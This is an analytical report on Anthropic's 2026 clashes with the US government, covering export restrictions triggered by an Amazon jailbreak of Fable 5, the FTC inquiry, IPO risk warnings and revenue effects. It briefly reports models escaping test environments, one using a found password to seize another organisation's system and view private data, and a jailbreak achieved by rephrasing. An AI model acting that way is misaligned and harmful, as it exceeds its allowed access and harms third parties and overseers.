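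Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the government's most formal account to a House committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, was responsible for such work. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, a single narrow jailbreak hardly seems to justify a worldwide ban.

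### Whether the order was a punishment

Anthropic was already suing the government when the letter arrived, and a judge had found that the Pentagon's actions against the company were probably retaliation. Many people therefore suspected that Commerce was punishing it too. Rozenshtein wrote that, on Anthropic's version of the facts, the order looked at best like an overreaction and at worst like part of a "vindictive campaign". He added that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities in a similar way. Two days after the order, Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by boasting that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that every passing day proved the Pentagon right.

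Hegseth's post shows that he was pleased, but not that he was involved in the decision. Kessler told Congress that the defence, state and energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter the way they would review an export licence application. This makes Pentagon involvement somewhat less likely, but it also means that nobody outside Commerce had to approve an order with worldwide effects.

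Several facts suggest that punishment was not the main motive. The complaint came from Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. Analysts told Roytburg that Amazon sells competing models and might not mind if Anthropic struggled, but that motive would be commercial rather than political. Commerce also lifted the restrictions once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, whereas the Pentagon kept its designations after months of litigation. After attacking the company's ideology in February, officials complained in June mostly about how it had handled a security report.

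Officials' explanations suggest that they were annoyed as well as worried. They told Fox Business that Anthropic could have avoided the restrictions by engaging more deeply, and that the episode had damaged their trust in the company. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of an executive order on AI that Trump had signed on 2 June. Officials who expected special care from the company might have seen a technical disagreement as defiance.

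The evidence fits an overreaction to a real report better than a plan to punish Anthropic, though the company's bad relationship with the government probably made the reaction harsher. This is less damning than what the California court found about the Pentagon, but it should not reassure investors much, because a company cannot prevent an overreaction by keeping quiet about politics.

### What Anthropic gave in return

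In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick said that talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had put appropriate safeguards in place. He allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) described these partners as major American companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted for another four days.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The company admitted that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during routine coding. The fix therefore made the product slightly worse for customers, although Anthropic considered the original flaw minor.

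The company also promised to give government officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued nearly two years of joint work. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents the promises as the reason Commerce dropped the licence requirement. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

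### What customers lost

Fable 5 had been available for only about three days when access ended, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Customers could return to older Claude models, which had been Anthropic's best until that week. This limited the immediate damage. The same order would have broken far more products if customers had been using the model for a year.

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes software for drafting and managing lawsuits, had already begun building on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion employed developers in Canada, so the restrictions would have affected it even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans. It said each day of the restrictions disrupted its product and operations, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is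 Suing the U.S*.

Legion did not blame Anthropic, writing in its complaint that the company "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. That helps Anthropic, but a customer that doesn't blame the company may still keep a competitor's model ready. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No court ruled on whether Commerce had the power it claimed.

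The organisations using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems lost access to it for at least two weeks. Axios reported that the shutdown also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Chris Wysopal, who co-founded the security company Veracode and signed the executives' letter, told Roytburg that taking such models offline hurts defenders as well as attackers. He said the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it fix the flaw.

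David Linthicum, the cloud analyst, predicted that foreign customers might gradually switch to suppliers in their own countries. They had the strongest reason to switch, since the order was aimed at them and a better-designed version would cut off only them. But he pointed out that Europe had no real alternative to the American models, so a European company that wanted to leave might have had to choose a Chinese model. Linthicum expected a settlement within 48 hours and another clash six weeks later. The settlement took much longer, and no report of a second restriction on Anthropic's models had appeared by early December.

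American businesses had a different worry, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig described to its clients. If the government restricted a model but the supplier kept it running, a company might itself have to stop foreign employees and contractors from using it. It would also have to find every internal tool that automatically sent requests to the model. A bank with staff in twenty countries might reasonably prefer a model that nobody expected the government to restrict, even if it was slightly worse.

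### Limits on other developers' models

No other developer is known to have received a similar order. OpenAI's new model did go through a government review, which the company called unsustainable, according to Axios. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June, the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, an unnamed developer, presumably OpenAI, said it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The developer had shared the partners' names with officials and expected a wider release within weeks.

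The government was therefore limiting more than one company's models, but it treated Anthropic much more severely. Anthropic had to withdraw a product already on sale, under threat of prosecution, while the other developer agreed to a delay before release. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the government heard about Amazon's findings only after Fable 5 was public. It doesn't explain why officials chose a worldwide licence requirement over giving Anthropic a few days to fix the flaw.

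### Whether it could happen again

Business Standard reported that Anthropic had warned investors of a possible repeat of the restrictions. Little had changed in law by then to prevent one. Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change", and BIS could still send a letter without publishing a rule or consulting other departments. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government.

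A court ruling that remote use is not an export would make a repeat of the June order less likely. Congress could make a repeat more likely by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would remove the main legal objection to the order. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped a test and hacked a start-up, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Such a law could let the government stop a model without relying on export rules.

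Commerce has since extended its rules on remote access, but for hardware. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule on the remote use of advanced chips and servers. It requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule controls the chips themselves, so it does not seem to depend on the claim that using a computer remotely is an export. The department has also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). That rule, from the last days of the Biden administration, had put some model weights on the list of controlled technology, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

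Published standards would probably help Anthropic more than simply limiting the government's power. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, so that developers would know in advance when they needed a licence. Members of Congress from both parties criticised the department's approach at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to major policies being sent to individual companies in private letters. Kessler expected more rules on the release of advanced models, but said that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security.

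Anthropic has proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. Its four criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the last, because Roytburg reported that the researchers had only needed to rephrase a question. Officials and developers could still disagree about such a case, but they would be using the same criteria.

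Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a law that would let the government stop the release of models that outside testers found too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Under such a law, the government could still block an Anthropic product, but the company would know beforehand what test the product had to pass.

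## The warning that political positions could bring selective treatment

The prospectus that Anthropic made public on 26 October 2026 also warned of possible future government action. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the risk section was longer than in the confidential version Reuters had reviewed. In a passage that Stanciuc quoted, Anthropic wrote that its public positions on AI safety and its dealings with policymakers "could subject us to heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It also wrote that its advocacy and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". The criticism is on record, but investors have to judge for themselves whether it will lead to official action.

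The filing does not name President Trump or his administration, though Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios as saying that "the subtext is clear". Leaving out the name means the warning will still apply under the next president and also covers Congress and the states, and it avoids starting a new dispute during the share sale.

According to Stanciuc, Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. In February 2026, for example, it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The company may have a commercial reason for its political activity as well as a principled one. Semafor noted in June that most of the company's fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it was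 trying to hire.

### The quarrel over AI regulation

Anthropic wants the government to regulate companies like itself. In its policy priorities, it argues that a technology moving as fast as AI "should not be governed by the industry alone", and that the law should make AI companies publish evaluations of catastrophic risks and summaries of their safety tests. In 2025 it opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill. That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture". Anthropic replied that month that it had hired policy experts from both parties and that its advisory council included former senior Trump officials.

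PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted that Dario Amodei had published an essay in September 2026, a few weeks before the filing, arguing for slower development of the most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The same month, Trump attacked Amodei on Truth Social and called him a "perfect little angel".

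Trump's tone soon changed, at least in public. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had dinner with Amodei on 27 September and told TIME magazine the next day that he liked him. He also said that Amodei's views on safety were "much different, I think, than what is portrayed in the media". This is hard to reconcile with a steady campaign against the company, but it also shows how much can depend on the president's personal impressions, which could change again as quickly.

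In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out what he wanted Congress to pass. His plan for the leading laboratories included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Sacks, who still advised Trump, again called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

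Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Established companies may ask for strict rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot. Trump made a related point when he told TIME that regulation could put AI companies out of business. Anthropic could easily pay for a team of resident evaluators, while a start-up with fifty employees might struggle. Altman and Hassabis supported the September call, but their support does not rule out regulatory capture, because large companies often agree on rules that protect them all.

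The charge is weaker against other parts of Amodei's plan. A power to block training would apply to Anthropic's most valuable work, and a compulsory wait would hurt the leading laboratory most. The plan also targets frontier laboratories, so whether it hurts small companies depends largely on how Congress defines a frontier laboratory. Sacks may still be right that Anthropic would benefit on balance, but that would be a reason to reject the proposal, not to treat the company differently from its competitors.

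### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and testimony before accusing a company of wrongdoing, and it decides which companies to investigate. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members, which made it easier for a president's views to influence those decisions.

On 30 September a senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories for dangers to consumers (BNN Bloomberg, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Technology leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). In October the FTC sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request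 similar to a subpoena. According to Almazora, the demand covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security.

OpenAI received one too. Each ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On the day Anthropic's prospectus became public, the FTC demanded that some of the company's executives testify. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. That could happen without a trial, since companies often settle with the FTC by accepting a twenty-year order on how they run their products.

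Curi thought the government's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning about disproportionate scrutiny, but that goes further than the facts she reported. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, and the agency planned to send demands to more organisations later. The agency confirmed only Anthropic by name, but that may reflect what it chose to publicise more than whom it was investigating. The publicity could still be unfair, because being the only company named, on the day it was pitching its shares to investors, could hurt Anthropic even if its rivals had received identical letters.

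A consumer protection agency would also have good reason to look into Anthropic's model testing, whatever it thought of the company's politics. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that four of its models had broken out of their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. An error during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system, where it viewed one person's private data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no sign that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

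The outcome of the FTC's inquiry will be better evidence of whether Anthropic is being treated selectively than the decision to open it. Anthropic's complaint will look much stronger if the FTC eventually imposes strict terms on the company and treats OpenAI leniently for comparable incidents.

### Antitrust review of cloud and chip deals

Anthropic also warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny. Amazon and Google are its shareholders and competitors as well as its suppliers. Broadcom helps Google design its AI chips. Competition authorities might worry that an investor like Amazon or Google would learn a rival's plans, or that the deals would keep other AI companies from getting enough chips.

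US law covers partial share purchases as well as full takeovers, if they may substantially reduce competition. An investigation could delay new investment or stop a partner from enforcing an exclusive term. In a serious case, the government could ask a court to make a partner sell its stake. This would hurt Anthropic more than a fine, because its growth depends on capacity it has ordered from these companies.

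For now this is only a fear. Regulators' interest in the deals also began before the quarrel. The FTC started studying Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and Microsoft's in OpenAI, in January 2024 under President Biden, and it published a staff report a year later. The Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic in a case about internet search, but it dropped the request in March 2025, under Trump. Anthropic's safety advocacy was already well known by then, so the administration passed up an easy chance to disrupt its funding. It might choose differently now, but new scrutiny of the deals would not by itself be evidence of a grudge, and the natural comparison would be how regulators treat Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

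### Testing before release

One risk listed in the prospectus is the White House's framework for examining AI models before release. Developers give officials early access to a new model to look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The process is voluntary, but developers who don't take part risk export restrictions like those imposed in June.

The main commercial danger is delay. Suppose two companies finish similar models in the same week, and officials clear one after ten days and the other after forty. The first company could win a month of new contracts, even if the government never formally refused the second anything. The second would find it very hard to prove that politics caused the delay, because officials could say its model raised harder questions.

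The government has clearly begun testing, but it has tested OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The administration can also cite the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards as a reason for wanting early access.

Anthropic can't easily object to testing in itself, since Amodei wants it to be mandatory. But Trump's dislike of regulation may increase the risk of favouritism, because a voluntary process lets officials decide what to test and how long to take.

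### Government contracts

Of the measures Anthropic listed, worse treatment in government contracts has the clearest precedent, because the government has already excluded the company from Pentagon work and, for a time, from civilian agencies. Lin's injunction ended the open order to stop using Claude, but an injunction can't make officials prefer Claude when they compare bids. Officials weigh price against more subjective qualities, such as reliability, so unfair treatment could be harder to see. A losing bidder can challenge the decision, but it would need evidence that something improper had influenced the score.

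A lost contract is also often consistent with good purchasing. Fortune reported that in June the Pentagon announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". An army has good reasons not to depend on one supplier, even one it gets on well with. Hegseth's "forever" is much harder to explain this way, since a buyer interested only in performance would allow for the possibility of the product improving.

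### Visas for Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's list of possible consequences includes "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", as quoted in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). Anthropic separately gives the more ordinary warning that changes in immigration policy, which would affect every technology company, could make skilled workers harder to recruit and keep. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) focused on this second warning.

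An employer that hires foreign workers needs the government's permission at several points. It files a petition for each worker who needs an H-1B visa, a temporary permit for specialised jobs, and officials can request more evidence or refuse. If the worker applies from abroad, a consular officer can also refuse the visa, and courts almost never review such refusals. To sponsor a worker for permanent residence, an employer usually needs a certificate from the Department of Labor first. Officials could therefore obstruct applications for Anthropic's employees one at a time, without announcing any policy toward the company.

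Rahman reports that the government approved H-1B status for 219 Anthropic workers between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. The administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on some petitions. Even if the fee had applied to all 219 workers, the total would have been about $22.6 million, or roughly 0.13% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Losing people would cost far more than the fees. A few researchers may be the only people at the company who understand a training method, and a competitor abroad would readily hire them.

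Anthropic has not reported that any of this has happened. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that the filing identifies no completed visa action and does not say how many employees could be affected. The administration has, however, used immigration measures against individual companies, suspending Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology firms from the certification programme for permanent workers. This makes Anthropic's fear more plausible, because it shows that the government can single out an employer and is willing to do so. But a similar suspension of Anthropic would not clearly prove political punishment, since neither Microsoft nor Adobe is known for fighting the president over AI safety.

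### Nationalization or a government stake

The most extreme political risk in the prospectus is nationalization, in which the government would take ownership of Anthropic or its technology. Nolan included it in a list of the filing's most striking warnings. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. A president acting alone would also face a serious legal obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use in February, could give the government some control over what Anthropic supplies without giving it ownership.

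Trump told TIME on 28 September that he would not nationalise the leading AI laboratories, but when asked about taking shares in them, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that," as Stan reported. He cited the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which he said had made the government about $60 billion. He had already floated the idea in June, when he told reporters that a partnership between the public and the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake in July. Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a government stake in Anthropic.

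If the government bought a stake in every large laboratory at a fair price, it would be treating them all alike, though existing shareholders might still dislike having it as a co-owner. A stake in OpenAI alone could be worse for Anthropic than a stake in both. The government would profit when OpenAI won customers from Anthropic, while also investigating both companies, testing their models and choosing between their bids. This could affect decisions even if no official bore Anthropic any ill will.

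### What would show selective treatment

Anthropic told investors that it might face enforcement that rivals in a similar position would not. A reasonable test is to find a rival in the same position and see whether the government treated it better. Courts use a similar test when defendants say that prosecutors singled them out. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that such defendants must show that the government could have prosecuted others like them but did not.

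The test has two weaknesses. Only a few companies make models as advanced as Anthropic's, so there may be no rival in the same position. Rivals may also have avoided trouble by giving in early, in which case the government would appear to treat everyone equally even though it had punished one company to control the rest. Failing to find a rival that was treated better is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

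Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for use on the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful uses" without its two restrictions. On this comparison, losing the Pentagon as a customer was not selective treatment, because the Pentagon dropped a supplier that rejected its terms and kept those that accepted them.

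The limits in OpenAI's classified contract complicate this a little. If they had been as firm as Anthropic's, the Pentagon would have given OpenAI what it punished Anthropic for requesting. But the Pentagon seems to have kept control of OpenAI's limits, so OpenAI probably conceded the point that mattered most to Hegseth.

The measures that went beyond the Pentagon's own purchases are harder to test, because no current rival refused the clause, so nobody can be certain how the government would have treated one that did. The nearest precedent is from 2018, when Google, under pressure from employees, decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Trump was president then too, and the government neither declared Google a security risk nor told other companies to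 avoid it.

Google's case is an imperfect precedent because Google was leaving a single project, while Anthropic wanted to stay in classified systems on terms the Pentagon disliked. The military also relied on Claude far more than it ever had on Google's image software. Still, the government treated the two companies very differently. That difference fits the California court's finding that the government retaliated against Anthropic better than the Washington court's view that the dispute was essentially about a contract, although the Washington judges were considering only the exclusion from Pentagon supplies.

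The second case comes from December. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to a summary by the news site Digg. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. Both companies had told the government that their AI had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

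Here the two companies were in nearly the same position, and the government made the same request of both. OpenAI had signed the Pentagon's contract and Anthropic had sued the Pentagon, but this apparently made no difference to the NSA. The most likely reason for the request is what the models had found, so an investor who assumed that every government demand on Anthropic was retaliation would have misread this one.

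The government made only a request, though, which is weaker evidence about selective treatment than an order would be. On 5 December the companies issued a joint statement that announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. If the government later responds by restricting Anthropic's research but not OpenAI's, that would be a much better example of selective treatment than anything in the request.

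## Effects on revenue, customers and the share sale

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, according to Rahman's report on the public filing, about three and a half times its revenue for all of 2025. From March onwards, it also told judges that the government's actions could cost it billions. A company growing this fast can lose many customers and still grow, so the accounts alone can't show what the government's stance cost it. Most of the direct evidence of harm comes from Anthropic itself.

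### What Anthropic told the courts

The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's court declarations, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised in August. Before the March injunction, defence contractors that used Claude in government work began to review their reliance on it, and many looked for a way to stop relying on it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns.

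Most of this evidence shows that customers were worried, not that Anthropic lost sales. The partner is the only customer in the court's summary that had definitely switched, and the summary does not give the value of the work it moved. Some of the hundred may have stayed once their lawyers read the Pentagon's formal letter, which was narrower than Hegseth's post. A hundred is also small compared with the more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to the October filing. But Anthropic probably had fewer customers of that size in March, and the customers with the most government business to protect may have been among its largest.

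Trade associations for government contractors gave the court a second account. They described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and said some members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government to keep their Pentagon contracts. Their account is useful because they spoke for Anthropic's customers rather than the company, but they also had an interest in the result, since they feared the government might treat their own members the same way.

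Anthropic's largest estimates were forecasts that it could lose "50–100 percent" of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Both forecasts assumed that the government's measures would stand in full and that Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors. The March injunction prevented that after about a month, largely averting the forecast losses.

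Nobody seems to have tested the figures closely. The government did not dispute that the measures would discourage speech, so Lin did not need to decide whether the likely loss was $200 million or $5 billion. The company's own claims varied nearly as widely. According to Rahman, it said in its lawsuit that hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk.

In April, the D.C. Circuit described "a relatively contained risk of financial harm". This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's estimate, because the judges were considering only the narrower designation, not Hegseth's wider ban. They gave no figure, and a loss of several hundred million dollars could fit their description and still hurt Anthropic considerably.

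### How much agencies could take away

Anthropic said that contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle. Losing those contracts would therefore directly remove no more than that share. The table's revenue figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 come from *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-assisted analysis of the public filing. The half-year figure matches Rahman's.

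| Period | Revenue | 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | $46 million |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | $163 million |
| First nine months of 2026 | about $33.3 billion | $333 million |

If agencies accounted for less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, they paid it less than about $163 million in those six months, and losing all of that could not produce a loss in the billions. If fourth-quarter revenue only equals the third quarter's $17.0 billion, revenue for 2026 would be about $50 billion, and agencies would account for at most about $500 million of it. A loss of $2 billion, the smallest that fits "multiple billions", would then have to include at least $1.5 billion from contractors, partners and customers worried about Anthropic's reputation.

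The 1% is a share of annual revenue, so applying it to half a year assumes that agencies' share stayed about the same throughout. It probably fell after February, in which case the true figure for the half-year is lower. The calculation also depends on a more doubtful assumption, that the 1% includes all revenue from government use. It covers contracts with agencies, but the Pentagon got Claude through other companies, including Amazon and Palantir. If Anthropic counts what those companies pay it as commercial revenue, the government's real share of its sales is larger than 1%.

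Anthropic's two estimates also suggest that its defence-related clients may have been worth $2 billion to $4 billion a year, or 4% to 8% of revenue of $50 billion. This inference assumes that the whole $2 billion loss came from contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that Anthropic lost between half and all of their business. The range is plausible for a company that sells mainly to other businesses, since many large American companies do some work for the Pentagon. But Anthropic may have included customers with no defence work in its total.

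Roytburg reported a June statement from the Pentagon about moving two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The statement supported the Pentagon's argument that it could manage without Claude, so it deserves the same caution as Anthropic's declarations. The two-thirds figure is also a share of workflows, not revenue, so a workflow that summarises a few emails counts as much as one that analyses intelligence all day, although the second would bring Anthropic far more money.

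It is also hard to say how much of that loss the designation caused. The March injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had never challenged the department's right to choose its contractors. Given the deadlock over contract terms, the department would probably have replaced Claude even if it had not declared Anthropic a security risk. Any loss of contractors' business is easier to attribute to the designation, because many contractors had no objection to Anthropic's terms.

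### Growth after the February order

Annualised revenue is recent revenue, usually for one month, scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by May 2026, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. The February order came between those dates.

Annualised figures can mislead because they assume that customers will keep spending at the same rate. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned investors to work from the audited accounts instead. In this case, the annualised and reported figures agree fairly well. Hetzscholdt puts second-quarter revenue at $11.555 billion, in line with *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). Four such quarters would total $46.2 billion.

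Revenue in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the order, was about 2.4 times that of the first. Anthropic also beat the forecast it had given investors, which Futurum Group reported as $10.9 billion in revenue and an operating profit of $559 million. Hetzscholdt puts the actual profit at $974 million. Anthropic made the forecast before Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, so the shutdown probably did little damage to the quarter's sales. Beating the forecast doesn't show whether the February order hurt sales, because Anthropic made the forecast months after that order and had presumably allowed for any customers it had already lost.

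Growth then slowed sharply, to about 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz, working from a slightly lower early figure, thought this was not good by Anthropic's standards. He offered several explanations, none involving the government: users had disliked some of the company's Opus models, Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's rival model Astra was impressive. Some people also blamed the season, since customers may use AI less in summer.

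The timing is also evidence against the government being the main cause of the slowdown. Contractors were most uncertain in March, when Hegseth's ban was new, yet Anthropic grew fastest in the three months that followed. However, large companies can take months to agree on a software contract and longer to use the software heavily. If a bank broke off talks in March, it might otherwise have started spending heavily only in August, so the lost revenue would appear in the slower quarter.

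Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue came from models no more than six months old. At the third quarter's rate, that is over $13 billion every three months. Customers denied a new model could use an older one, so a restriction would not cost Anthropic the whole amount. But far more of its revenue depends on releasing new models than on selling to government agencies, so on these figures a long export restriction on a successful model could do more harm than losing every government contract.

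### What comparison would show a loss

The growth figures compare Anthropic with its own past. To measure the harm, an investor would need to compare Anthropic's revenue with what it would have been if the government had left the company alone. Nobody can observe that, but Anthropic's billing records would allow a reasonable estimate.

One way to estimate the order's effect on revenue is to compare defence contractors with similar companies that do no government work. Suppose each group spent $100 million on Claude in the quarter before the order, and in the next full quarter the contractors spend $150 million and the other companies spend $240 million. If the contractors' spending would otherwise have grown as fast as the other companies', Anthropic has lost $90 million of sales in that quarter, even though its revenue from contractors rose by half.

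The two groups would have to have been growing at similar rates before February, or the gap might only reflect contractors' stricter security rules. If the order caused the gap, the gap should also have narrowed after Lin's March injunction blocked Hegseth's ban, at least among contractors whose Claude use had nothing to do with Pentagon work. Records of the same contractors' spending on OpenAI's models would help distinguish companies that had switched from those that had cut back on AI.

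Even this comparison would miss some of the harm. If the government's accusations also frightened companies with no government contracts, both groups would spend less, and the gap between them would understate the loss. The delayed purchases that Nolan found among the filing's warnings would also be hard to spot, because they would appear in the accounts only as slightly slower growth.

When Anthropic wrote the warning that Business Standard carried in October, it had months of sales data from after the order. Its use of the word "may" is mild evidence that it had not found a large loss it could clearly trace to the government.

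### What partners and customers did

Amazon and Google continued to do business with Anthropic after Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The investment firm inter.capital dates Amazon's further commitment of up to $25 billion and a deal between Anthropic, Google and Broadcom to April 2026, within two months of the order.

Google and Amazon had financial reasons to keep working with Anthropic. Anthropic's April brief to the D.C. Circuit lists Google and Amazon's cloud business as the only publicly held companies that owned at least 10% of its shares. If either had dropped Anthropic, it would have damaged its own investment and lost a very large buyer of computing power. By April, Lin had also blocked the ban on contractors' other dealings with the company. The April deals therefore show that the cloud companies would keep working with Anthropic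 while the remaining designation was in force, but not what Amazon would have done if a court had upheld Hegseth's ban and the Pentagon had made it choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Smaller partners had less reason to risk staying with Anthropic. A consulting firm that owns no Anthropic shares and can run its product on another model loses little by switching, as the partner working for the Food and Drug Administration did. Because the FDA is not part of the Pentagon, that switch suggests that the February orders, which told every agency to stop using Claude, affected private companies' choices well outside defence, at least until the injunction.

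Other companies had good reasons to keep using Claude. It handled between 42% and 54% of the AI coding work at large companies, against about 21% for OpenAI, according to surveys cited by inter.capital. A company whose programmers relied on Claude would have to retrain them, run new security checks and perhaps accept worse results if it switched. This may explain why revenue kept rising even as many customers asked anxious questions.

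The dispute may also have won Anthropic some customers. Amodei said the company's app had climbed to second place in Apple's App Store, and the D.C. Circuit cited that ranking when it discounted the claim of harm. Five technology trade associations and several groups of investors backed Anthropic's request for a stay. There is little evidence that the publicity produced lasting revenue. App Store rankings mostly reflect recent downloads, many by people who never pay, and an individual subscriber brings in far less than a company whose engineers use Claude all day.

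Much of Anthropic's later growth also came from Claude Code, its programming tool, whose sales were rising very quickly before most people had heard of the quarrel with the Pentagon. The tool passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to inter.capital. The growth since then should not be credited to the dispute, nor does it prove that the dispute did no harm.

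### The November share sale

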